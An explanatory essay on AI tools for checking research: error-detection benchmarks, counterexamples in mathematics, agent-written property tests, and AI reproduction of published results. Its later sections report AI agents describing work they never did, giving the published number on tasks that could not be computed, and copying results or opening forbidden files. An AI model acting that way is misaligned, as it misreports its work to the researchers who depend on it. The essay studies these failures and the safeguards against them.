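From January to April 2026, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) generated 1,000 economics papers on the effects of policies such as taxes, subsidies and regulations. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Opus 4.6 proposes a question, downloads real public data, writes and runs the analysis, and drafts the paper. Eleven models from seven providers help rank ideas, audit code and review drafts, and no model evaluates its own work. The two economists still did not know how good the papers were, and hiring experts to read them all would have cost too much, so they needed another way to check them.

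The first step was to decide what would count as an error. The resulting CRED codebook ("Classification of Research Errors and Defects") covers the critical types of error that a study of a policy can contain, though its developers do not claim that it covers every possible error. They expect to keep revising it, so they compare it to the International Classification of Diseases, which has gone through many revisions. The current results use version 0.92.

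The benchmark measures recall only for the types of error in the codebook, so missing any other type does not lower a checker's score. The main test uses papers with one known error each, and by September 2026 it covered 80 configurations of AI checkers.

Recall on this test has risen quickly. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, about 18 months later, the best models found five out of six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol became the first to find 99%.

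The reliability of a clean report also depends on how many of the papers have severe errors. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an Economist article on an AI check of the 1,000 APE papers. The check found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842, and some of the severe errors invalidated the main result. Suppose 84.2% of papers have a severe error and a checker wrongly reports one in 10% of the others. If its recall on these papers matches its recall on the benchmark, the chance that a paper it passes has no severe error is as follows.

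| Recall | No severe error among papers that pass |
|---|---|
| 30% (first reasoning models) | 19% |
| 83% (February 2026) | 50% |
| 99% (July 2026) | 94% |

On these assumptions, a paper that got a clean report from the best checker in February 2026 still had an even chance of containing a severe error. The July figure is far better, but it may be too optimistic because the count of 842 came from an AI, and errors that arise naturally in a paper may be harder to find than those in the benchmark.

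Recall also falls when a paper contains more than one error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested 18 configurations on papers with two errors, but these did not include all the newest models. The 99% figure may therefore not hold for papers with several errors, which probably include many of the APE papers.

A checker that misses some errors is more useful for deciding whether to trust a paper than for correcting it. Suppose a paper has two errors, and a checker has an 80% chance of finding each, independently of the other. It misses both only 4% of the time, so the paper is unlikely to get a clean report. But 32% of the time it finds exactly one, and an author who corrects only that error will publish the other. Running the checker again on the corrected paper would catch many of these leftover errors at little extra cost.

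Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision by having an expert judge whether reported errors were real. They tested Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it. The record recall and the precision results therefore come from different models, and the 99% figure alone does not show that Codex 5.6 Sol raises few false alarms.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the checker's confidence scores were too poorly calibrated to be used for deciding when human review is unnecessary. If the scores were well calibrated, verdicts with 95% confidence would be right about 95% of the time, and a journal could, for instance, skip human review whenever the checker was at least 95% confident.

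Checking has become much cheaper. The lowest price of achieving 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest price of achieving 20% recall fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Combinations of models, mostly ones that anyone can download and run, gave especially good value. A checker with 50% recall gives little assurance about a paper that passes, but it can cheaply find many of the bad papers in a large collection.

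### Checking published papers

Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues, the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. It reported an average of 4.7 errors per paper and at least one error in all but 19 papers. The researchers then examined all 316 reported errors in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. These 60 papers were not a typical sample, because the checker had reported at least one potentially serious error in each. The researchers had also developed the checker themselves, so an independent group might have confirmed fewer errors.

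Most of the errors were minor. In one paper, the text gave 500 steps for a procedure and a table gave 1,000. But an error in another paper invalidated three of its four main theoretical results. That paper used a ratio to compare a rule that always picks one exact action with a rule that picks at random from a continuous range, and the ratio does not exist in that case.

The checker and the researchers often disagreed about which errors were serious. Of the 100 confirmed errors that at least one of them rated as serious, they agreed on only 62. Counts of serious errors are therefore less reliable than counts of all errors.

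Many false alarms came from converting the PDF into text. In one paper, the conversion dropped a square root sign from a correct formula, so the checker received an incorrect one. In another, the checker misread the indentation of an algorithm and attached an "else" to the wrong condition. It also objected when a paper used Z for a quantity that usually has a different symbol, even though the authors had defined it clearly. Bianchi and colleagues report that people can usually recognize conversion errors from the checker's explanation.

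The checker's corrections were less reliable than its error reports. It proposed corrections for 207 of the 240 confirmed errors, and the researchers accepted 157, which is 75.8% of the proposed corrections and 65% of the confirmed errors. The 33 errors it proposed no correction for typically involved contradictions that were difficult to resolve or would have required substantial rewriting.

The number of reported errors per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices do not fully explain this, because the number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. Authors may have become more careless, but papers may also have fit more formulas and results into the same space, giving the checker more to flag.

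Economists have started to use similar tools. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) reports that several of the top five economics journals were trying a commercial checker called Refine. Ben Golub, one of its creators, said Refine found problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals had already reviewed.

For the article that Cowen quotes, Refine checked 100 papers that those five journals had accepted in 2026, and a human reviewer looked over the serious errors. Refine reported 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, and at least one grave error in one paper in ten. Its issues include questions of interpretation, so the 42 per paper can't be compared directly with the 4.7 errors that Bianchi and colleagues report. The check of the APE papers used different methods from the check of the published ones, and The Economist warns that the two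 are not directly comparable, so the results don't show that the APE papers are eight times as likely to have a severe error.

*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five of them, and all five reports were correct. One mistake was in a proof that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written, and the theorem still seems to hold once it is corrected. The co-author had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier. Some of the other reports included explicit counterexamples to published theorems.

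Five correct reports out of five is encouraging but weak evidence of high precision. If only 55% of such reports were correct, five in a row would all be correct about one time in 20. Castillo-Ramirez also does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. The experience shows that an expert can check a specific report quickly. Confirming that a lemma fails in a particular case can take minutes, while checking every proof in a paper could take weeks.

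Running Bianchi and colleagues' checker on the roughly 42,000 papers submitted to arXiv in October 2026 would cost about $21,000. At 4.7 reports per paper, it would produce nearly 200,000 reports. Reading them would take a person more than 16,000 hours, even at five minutes each.

Authors can reduce this work by checking their own drafts with AI, since they already know the material. Many mathematicians now do so before posting a paper, according to Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). As this becomes common, the errors left in new papers will increasingly be ones that AI checkers tend to miss. A journal that runs a similar checker should expect lower recall on these papers than on older ones.

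### What the paper alone cannot settle

A checker does best when the evidence of an error is in the material it is given. It can add up a column, compare a table with the sentence that describes it, or notice that the code drops observations that the paper claims to include. It can sometimes use outside knowledge to find an error too. One paper that Bianchi and colleagues checked gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs, and the checker correctly pointed out, without a search tool, that the dataset had only about 0.3 million.

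Invented data are much harder to detect because they can be perfectly consistent. Suppose a paper reports a survey of 400 farmers. The averages are possible for 400 people, the percentages add up, and rerunning the code on the attached spreadsheet reproduces the tables in the paper. All of this could be true even if nobody interviewed a single farmer. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers, depending on the setup.

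AI-written papers often describe work that the AI did not do. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine AI agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on open scientific problems. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that never took place or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records. A checker that reads only the paper cannot compare it with those records. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a test on hidden methodological failures in the work of two AI research systems. Auditors who saw only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, since half the cases were faulty. With records of how the systems had done the work, accuracy rose to 81.5%.

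Checking a paper can also miss false assumptions about the world. Studies of a policy often compare places that adopted it with places that did not, assuming that both would have followed the same trend without it. A checker can test whether the trends matched before the policy began, and a mismatch is a real problem. But even if the trends matched, the assumption could be false, for example because a factory closed in one of the places the month the policy started. Discovering this requires knowledge of the place, because the paper may not mention the closure.

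A checker that compares text, tables and code is even less able to confirm that a paper's research question was worth asking. The article that Cowen quotes mentions a comparison in which APE papers differed from published papers mostly in their ideas and less in their execution. Given how many severe errors the AI check found, the execution may have been worse than that comparison suggested. But correcting all of those errors would not have improved the papers' research questions.

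## Searching for a counterexample or a failing test

A critic's complaint is much easier to verify when it comes with a counterexample, a single case in which a general claim fails. For example, the claim that $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime for every whole number $n \geq 0$ holds from 0 to 39, but at $n = 40$ the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone can do that multiplication, so it doesn't matter whether an expert or an unreliable AI system suggested trying 40.

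The 40 successes proved nothing about the next number. A failed search for a counterexample is informative only to the extent that the search was likely to find one if it existed.

### A counterexample that fits in one post

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra, and credited Anthropic's Claude Fable with work that led to it. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first one, so no two inputs can share an output.

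Alpöge's map takes $(x, y, z)$ to three numbers:

$$\begin{aligned} f_1 &= (1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\ f_2 &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\\ f_3 &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z. \end{aligned}$$

A checker has to confirm two things. The determinant must be constant, and a short calculation shows that it is −2 everywhere. Two different inputs must also give the same output. The input $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ clearly gives $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. For the input $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, both $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ equal $-\tfrac12$, so

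$$f_1 = -\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac{13}{2} + \tfrac94\cdot\tfrac14 = -\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14,$$

and $f_2$ and $f_3$ both come to 0. The map therefore has no inverse.

The formula is short enough for a single social media post (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*), but finding it was hard. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog, notes that the determinant of a map of this degree could have had well over a thousand non-constant terms, all of which cancel here, so trying formulas at random would almost certainly have failed. Confirming the result took very little time. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) dates its check with Isabelle, a program that verifies formal proofs, to the day of the announcement.

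The example refutes the conjecture in three dimensions, and also in every higher dimension because a map can leave the extra variables unchanged (*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). The two-dimensional conjecture is still open.

Counterexamples can expose errors in AI-written mathematics too. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes a case in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. He had Claude Fable and ChatGPT write an account of a piece of algebra from some classic papers, and he noticed nothing wrong when he read it. Another company's AI tool then reported that one claim was false and gave a counterexample. Buzzard found the counterexample far more convincing than a remark that the argument was hard to follow.

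Some claims cannot be refuted by one easily checked case. A claim that something exists, for instance, is not refuted by any number of failed attempts to find an example, though one example would prove it. Other claims combine "for every" with "there exists". One such conjecture, which GPT-6 Astra refuted in 2026, was that for every function of a certain kind, there is a graph with certain properties. The counterexample was a single function, but the model also had to prove that no graph has the required properties for that function, so confirming the counterexample meant checking a whole proof.

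### How much a failed search is worth

Suppose a claim has probability $p$ of being true before the search. Let $s$ be the chance that the search would find a counterexample if there were one. If someone verifies every find, so that there are no false alarms, then

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-s)}.$$

If the claim has an even chance of being true before the search, a failed search with $s$ = 90% raises that probability to 91%. With $s$ = 50% it rises to 67%, and with $s$ = 1% it hardly changes.

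Usually nobody knows $s$, but an experiment in *FrontierMath Erdős* gives some idea of how much it can vary. Adamczewski and Bloom asked five models to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures, most of them posed by Paul Erdős, and accepted only computer-checked formal proofs. In the main test, each model had one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300. The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets.

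GPT-6 Astra refuted the conjecture about graphs in all six attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 per attempt. It refuted a second conjecture in two of four attempts, and the successful ones cost $405 and $1,384. This second conjecture, which Erdős made in 1931, is that if every selection from a set of $n$ whole numbers has a different sum, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8, then the largest number is at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. A single failed attempt by GPT-6 Astra would have been decent evidence for the first conjecture and weak evidence for the second. The other four models refuted neither conjecture.

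Even these success rates are too optimistic as a guide to other conjectures, because they cover only conjectures that the model refuted. It also made 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures, some of which may be false, without settling any. Running the same model again helps less than its success rate suggests if it keeps trying similar ideas. For example, the two disproofs of the 1931 conjecture appear to be essentially the same.

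### The unit-distance conjecture

For almost 80 years, mathematicians found no counterexample to another conjecture of Erdős, and most experts believed it. It concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give $n-1$ such pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. A large grid gives more if it is rescaled so that a distance occurring in many directions becomes 1. For example, $65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2$, so a point well inside a grid has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$. Shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$ therefore gives about $8n$ pairs at distance 1.

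With larger numbers in place of 65, this method eventually gives more pairs than any fixed multiple of $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed $\delta > 0$, every arrangement has fewer than $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs once $n$ is large enough.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved this conjecture while being tested on a collection of Erdős's problems. The model's proof constructs arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for some fixed positive $\delta$ and infinitely many $n$. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

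The construction starts by treating each grid point $(a, b)$ as the number $a + bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. These numbers form a system with its own primes, and more complicated systems of the same general kind exist. Nine mathematicians examined the proof and published a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Sawin, one of the nine, explains there why the idea was easy to miss. The natural generalization is to choose one system and take more and more of its points. Every system then gives Erdős's old result again, so nothing suggests that a different one would help. The model instead limited the size of the numbers and moved to ever more complicated systems.

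The long failure to find a counterexample was weaker evidence for the conjecture than it looked. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, thinks most of the effort went into trying to prove the conjecture. Timothy Gowers had thought about it a little and never considered trying to disprove it. Jacob Tsimerman did look for a counterexample, and thought of using increasingly complicated systems, but found the approach daunting and got nowhere. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found one if they had spent as much time looking for it as they spent studying the model's proof. If Wood is right, few people had searched in a way that was likely to succeed.

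Nobody can confirm this counterexample by counting pairs, because with $\delta = 0.014$ the guaranteed number of pairs exceeds $8n$ only when there are more than $10^{64}$ points. People had to check the argument instead. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified it at OpenAI, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). They then asked outside experts, including Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory and soon became convinced. According to Victor Wang, the checking went fairly smoothly because the final argument took only a few pages. People might have been less willing to check a longer proof in detail.

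Computers have also checked the proof. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* recounts that a company produced a formal version within a week, but this version assumed a deep theorem of number theory without proving it. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used a newer model to produce a version that assumed only the basic axioms of mathematics. None of these checks required anyone to trust the model that found the proof.

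Such checks are necessary because, as Wood points out, one celebrated success does not show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof. Wood expects that an AI will often be able to convince people it has a proof more easily than it can find a correct one. A counterexample may also teach mathematicians less than a proof would. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several of the experts would have expected far richer mathematics from a proof that Erdős was right.

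### Searching new papers for false theorems

An AI checker can also look for counterexamples to the theorems in ordinary research papers. In October 2026, Proofs and Prompts described such a study for MathArena, a project that tests AI systems on mathematics. The researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and search for explicit counterexamples. A further step verified each proposed counterexample and graded its severity.

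The study used three grades. An "edge" case exploits a gap in the wording although the author's meaning is clear, as when a theorem about a set of points fails only for the empty set. A "minor" error has a simple repair, while a "major" one means that a central claim needs reworking. The percentages correspond to these numbers of papers:

| Result | January 2025 to July 2026 | August and September 2026 |
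|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 234 (36%) | 83 (61%) |
| Edge | 183 (28%) | 30 (22%) |
| Minor | 200 (30%) | 22 (16%) |
| Major | 39 (6%) | 2 (1.5%) |
| All papers | 656 | 137 |

The share of papers with major errors fell from 6% to 1.5%, but only two papers in the later group had one. At the earlier rate, about eight would have, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be only about 1%, so the rate probably did fall. The later rate could still plausibly be anywhere between 0.2% and 5%. The evidence for a fall in errors of all kinds is stronger, since the share of papers with any counterexample dropped from 64% to 39%.

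Tim Gehrunger, who worked on the study and wrote the post, thinks some authors had already run an AI check and corrected what it found, which would mean the papers have improved. Another possibility is that more of the recent papers are partly AI-generated, and that models are worse at finding errors in an AI's arguments. In that case the papers may be no better than before, and a check that finds no errors is weaker evidence than it used to be that a paper is correct.

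The first explanation seems more likely to account for most of the fall. Over a quarter of arXiv papers in the later period acknowledged using AI. If the search had missed every major error in a quarter of the papers, the rate would have fallen only from 6% to about 4.5%. To produce the whole drop, the search would have had to miss every major error in about three-quarters of the papers. That isn't impossible, since many authors may use AI without acknowledging it. But a counterexample can refute a false theorem however persuasive its proof is, although an AI might state its theorems with longer conditions that make a counterexample harder to find. Researchers could test this by planting false theorems in papers written with and without AI and comparing how many the search finds.

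A counterexample search also can't detect a common mistake, an invalid proof of a true theorem, because it only tests whether the theorem is true. Castillo-Ramirez's own paper contained a mistake of this sort, since the theorem still seems to hold after the correction. Work that builds on the theorem may be safe in such a case, but anyone who reuses the argument will repeat the mistake.

### Testing a program with generated inputs

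Programmers can search for counterexamples too. An ordinary test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected answer. In a property-based test, the programmer states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a computer generates inputs to look for one that breaks the rule.

Suppose a program shortens text by replacing each run of identical characters with its length and the character. It encodes "aaab" as "3a1b". A second function decodes the result by reading digits until it reaches a character that is not a digit, and then repeating that character. The rule is that decoding an encoded string must give back the original:

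$$\text{decode}(\text{encode}(s)) = s.$$

The programmer tries "aaab" and "hello", and both work. A property-based testing tool then generates hundreds of strings, including "b7bb". The encoder turns this into "1b172b", and the decoder breaks the rule by reading "172b" as 172 copies of "b".

Next the tool shrinks the failing input by deleting or simplifying characters as long as the input still fails. "7bb" still fails, and so does "7". The tool might end with "0", which makes it fairly obvious that the program confuses digits in the text with the lengths of runs. A failure on a page of random characters would be equally good evidence of a bug, but harder to understand.

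Fuzzing is a related method that runs a program on huge numbers of generated or altered inputs, usually to find crashes or memory errors. It often needs no rule beyond "this program should not crash". Many fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches, then make further changes to the inputs that reach new parts. Fuzzing is especially useful for finding security flaws, but it can miss wrong answers that don't cause a crash.

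Passing many generated tests suggests that a program rarely fails on inputs of that kind, but it may still fail on some. If it fails on exactly one of the 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit integer, 1,000 random tests have about a one in four million chance of including that value. The choice of inputs can therefore matter more than their number, and an AI that has read the code may be able to choose better ones.

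### AI agents that write the tests

The main obstacle to property-based testing is that someone has to think of good rules. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave this job to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent reads a module's code and documentation, proposes rules, writes tests for them and runs the tests. If a test fails, the agent considers whether the test itself is wrong before writing a bug report with a short program that reproduces the failure. Its instructions allow only rules supported by the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it.

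One function the agent tested splits a dictionary (a table of labels and values) into smaller pieces. Combining the pieces should give back the original. The test failed on a dictionary with two entries because the function returned the first entry twice and never reached the second. The developers accepted a correction.

Another bug was in NumPy, the most widely used Python library for numerical work. One of its functions draws random numbers from a distribution that contains only positive values, but rounding errors sometimes made it return negative ones. The agent's test used means of 100 million or more. A test limited to small means could have run for a long time without finding the problem. NumPy's developers accepted a correction here as well. The failing input was solid evidence of a bug, but it didn't show that the fix sketched in the agent's report was right. That fix would have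 replaced the negative numbers with zero, which the distribution also excludes.

Across 100 Python packages, the agent produced 984 bug reports at a total cost of $5,474. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. Because the sample was small, the share of valid bugs could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. Before discussing their verdicts, the reviewers agreed only modestly, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People can still disagree about whether a program's behavior is a bug after running it and seeing what it does on a given input.

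Maaz and colleagues estimate that finding a valid bug costs about $10. That may be slightly too low, since their 50 reports came from the 80% that Claude had scored highest. If none of the remaining 20% were valid, the cost would be about $12, not counting the time people spend reading reports. Scoring helped people decide which reports to read first. Of the 21 reports that got top marks under a revised scoring guide, 18 were valid.

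The study measured precision but not recall. The agent reported nothing in 147 of the 933 modules it tested, and nobody knows how many bugs those modules contain. Maaz and colleagues cite an earlier attempt that used older models without an agent. It captured at most 21% of the properties in the documentation, so it would have missed any bug that broke only the others.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

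The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, did measure recall. Teams built systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. The organizers planted flaws in real programs, so they knew what there was to find. *SoK* (2026), a research review of the competition, describes the August 2025 final as the largest evaluation of such systems.

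According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems searched 54 million lines of code and together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They repaired 43, which is 68% of those planted and 80% of those found. A team using only one of the seven systems should expect to find a smaller share of the flaws than all seven found together.

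The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, including one that the software's maintainers found and fixed in parallel. These are a better sign that the systems are useful outside a competition, but we can't use them to calculate recall because no one knows how many other flaws those 54 million lines contain.

Language models accounted for less than a quarter of the systems' spending. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models and the rest on other computing. The average cost was about $152 per successful task, such as demonstrating a flaw or repairing one. DARPA's program manager credited the combination of AI and other security techniques for the systems' success.

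DARPA then offered the finalists up to $200,000 each to use their systems on important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026. This is more than four times the number of unplanted flaws found in the final, although the teams had months to search and could propose which software to examine.

### When the test is wrong

A failing test proves that a program and a rule disagree, but the rule may be wrong. One rule that Maaz and colleagues' agent tested was that Easter always falls on a Sunday in March or April. A widely used Python library appeared to break this rule for the year 2480. One of its methods gave April 19, which the agent's test identified as a Friday, and another gave May 5.

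Both dates were correct. The first, April 19, is in the older Julian calendar, which will be 16 days behind the modern one by then, so it is the same Sunday as May 5 in the modern calendar. Orthodox Easter can also fall in May, contrary to the agent's rule. The library's maintainers replied that the behavior was intentional but agreed it was confusing. An AI reviewer that only reran the agent's test would have seen the same failure and might well have confirmed the false alarm.

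A rule can also be right for most inputs and wrong for the ones the program was built to handle. The agent expected an object called LookupDict to behave like an ordinary Python dictionary because of its name and the type it was built from. It did not, but a maintainer had explained in 2022 that it was never meant to. Similarly, the text-shortening program's failure on "0" may not matter if the program only ever receives DNA sequences, which consist of the letters A, C, G and T, but it is a serious bug if the program accepts text from users. A checker may not be able to tell from the code alone which inputs the program will receive.

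These disputes begin with a visible failure, but a mistaken rule that agrees with a mistaken program produces none. Suppose an AI believes that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. It writes a calendar function on that assumption, then a test requiring February to have 29 days in every such year. The test can run on a million years, including 1900, which was not a leap year, and pass every time. Generating more inputs would not help, because the program and the test contain the same mistake.

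Some rules avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to know the right answer. Decoding an encoded string should return the original, whatever the encoded form looks like. But such rules can be too weak. An encoder and decoder that both leave the text unchanged would satisfy this one without shortening anything. The agent's instructions include a similar rule for sorting, that a list should contain the same set of values before and after. A faulty function that turns 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2 passes, because a set ignores repetition. Checking that the length stays the same would catch this bug, and checking that each number is at least as large as the one before it would catch a function that does not sort at all.

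A different model can instead write the rules from the task description, without relying on the code. Maaz and colleagues cite a system that does this and returns any failures to the model writing the program. This led to better code than ordinary example-based tests did. A separate tester might notice that 1900 was not a leap year, but it helps less if the description is ambiguous. If the task is to sort invoices by date, both models may read 03/04/2026 as March 4, and every test will pass even if the company writes the day first.

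## Reproducing and replicating results with AI agents

Most numbers in a quantitative research paper come from a program, so an AI agent can check them by running code instead of only reading the text. How much the agent learns depends on how much of the original work it reuses. It can reproduce a result by rerunning the original code on the original data, or by writing new code from the paper's description of the analysis. It can also test the same claim on new data, which is called replication.

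### What a match or a mismatch means

A hypothetical study of free school breakfasts reports that pupils scored 57 on average at schools that served breakfast and 54 at schools that did not. The study's spreadsheet gives a score of 0 to every pupil who missed the test, and the analysis code includes these zeros in the averages. The pupils who took the test averaged 60 at both kinds of school. The breakfast schools' reported average is higher only because 95% of their pupils took the test, compared with 90% at the other schools.

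An agent that reruns the code gets 57 and 54, exactly as published. The arithmetic is right, but the rerun repeats the mistake that led to the wrong conclusion. An agent that writes its own code will probably leave out the absent pupils and get 60 and 60, and the mismatch could lead someone to discover the zeros. But if the paper doesn't mention absent pupils, the agent may average the zeros too, and two separately written programs will then give the same wrong answer.

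A replication would test pupils at other schools. If the gap appears again, it was probably not a fluke of the first sample, though the same mistake with absent pupils could still affect the new study. If the gap disappears, the original claim may be false, the new sample may be too small, or breakfasts may help only in some places.

| | What the agent reuses | What a match shows | What a mismatch may mean |
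|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Data and code | The code produces the published numbers | Missing files, a software problem, or a number copied wrongly into the paper |
| Rebuild | Data and the paper's description | The numbers follow from the method as the agent understood it | An error in the original code, a vague paper, or an error by the agent |
| Replication | The claim and the general method | The pattern also appears in new data | A false claim, chance, or different conditions |

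### How often people succeed

People often fail to reproduce published results too. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a project by the Institute for Replication, which organizes researchers to recheck published social science. In the project, 67 teams tried to reproduce 64 articles published in *Psychological Science* in 2024 and 2025. Starting from the authors' final dataset, the teams fully reproduced 58.2% of the articles and partly reproduced another 32.8%. Starting from the raw data, they fully reproduced only 28.4%.

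Missing files explain a good part of that drop. Authors had made the final data fully available for 74.6% of articles but the raw data for only 46.3%. Assuming a full reproduction requires complete data, the teams succeeded with about 78% of the articles that had complete final data and 61% of those that had complete raw data, which narrows the gap from 30 percentage points to 17. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the steps between the two datasets, such as excluding participants and constructing variables, which authors often don't document.

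The teams found at least one coding error or reporting inconsistency in about 63% of the articles. Most of these had only minor problems, but about a quarter of all the articles had a problem that could affect the results or how readers interpret them.

Reproduction rates are higher in fields whose journals require authors to share data and code. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* rechecked 110 articles from such journals and reproduced more than 85% of the claims. It also tried other reasonable analyses of the same data, and 72% of the statistically significant estimates remained significant and in the same direction. Repeating the original analyses exactly would not have shown that the other 28% failed this test.

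### Agents that have the code

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, separated the agents' mistakes from faults in the papers. They ran each paper's code by hand three times and kept only results that came out the same every time. They also included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. This gave them 221 tasks from 54 papers.

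Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and got every task right in 78.0% of the papers. For Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 62.1% and 35.8%. Much of the difference came from routine software problems, such as missing packages and file paths that existed only on the author's computer. Claude Code fixed all of these, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks. Neither agent did noticeably worse on papers published after its training data ended, so memory of the published results probably doesn't explain the scores. Both models are now several releases old.

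The workflow in *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) reproduced 87% of 92 studies that all used the same statistical method for estimating cause and effect. The failures came from incomplete files. For 67 of these studies, researchers had already confirmed at least one result by hand, so the rate on a random set of papers could be lower.

For *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) downloaded all the available replication packages (the data and code that accompany a paper) for articles published since 2000 in the five leading economics journals. Their AI workflow tried to reproduce the calculations in 4,452 packages and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%).

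One mismatched number is enough to flag an article, so a 78% flag rate does not mean that 78% of the articles are wrong. An article with 300 numbers, each with an independent 99.5% chance of matching, has a 78% chance of containing at least one mismatch. Some flags may also come from mistakes in the workflow. Schwartz and colleagues treat the reproduction step partly as a test of whether the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly, and they are still improving the workflow based on individual cases.

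In the psychology project, about 40% of the articles in which teams found problems had at least one that could affect the results. If the same share held for the flagged economics articles, about 1,400 of them would have such a problem. The true number could be very different, because the psychology project used human teams following a common protocol, and they looked for coding errors as well as mismatched numbers.

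The workflow also tested how much results depended on single data points. In 963 of the 1,908 articles tested, removing one unit of data changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. Some of these changes may matter little, because an estimate close to zero can easily double and most economics articles report many estimates. The test is most informative when the fragile estimate is the one that supports the article's main conclusion.

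### Hiding the published answer

An agent that can see the published result may report it without reproducing it. Alizadeh and colleagues reran their test with the original paper included. Claude Code's overall accuracy rose slightly, to 94.5%, but its accuracy on the ten impossible tasks fell from 100% to 63.3%. It tended to give the number printed in the paper instead of reporting that the calculation could not be done. Codex's accuracy on those tasks fell to 90%.

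Instructions can have a similar effect. Alizadeh and colleagues found that subtle changes in wording could push agents to search for whichever analysis matched the published result. Someone who asks an agent to "confirm" a finding may therefore get a match that is only weak evidence for it.

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, found that agents in early versions of their system often copied the published results. They solved this by hiding the paper from the agent that reproduces the results. One model reads the paper and writes a description of its methods without any results, along with blank copies of its tables. A separate agent gets the description, the blank tables and the original data, and writes code to fill in the tables. An ordinary program then compares each number with the published one. Further checks look for signs that the agent opened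 forbidden files or typed in results without calculating them.

### Social science without the code

Kohler and colleagues used 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had already classified as fully reproducible, so a mismatch was unlikely to come from broken original code. In the three best agents' reproductions, the coefficients (the size and direction of each effect) had the same sign as the published ones about 85% to 91% of the time.

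The best agent, running on GPT-5.4, got more than 80% of the coefficients to within 1.96 standard errors of the original values. That is the usual margin of error for a survey or an experiment, where it allows for differences between random samples. It is generous here because the agent had the original data, so a perfect reproduction would have matched exactly.

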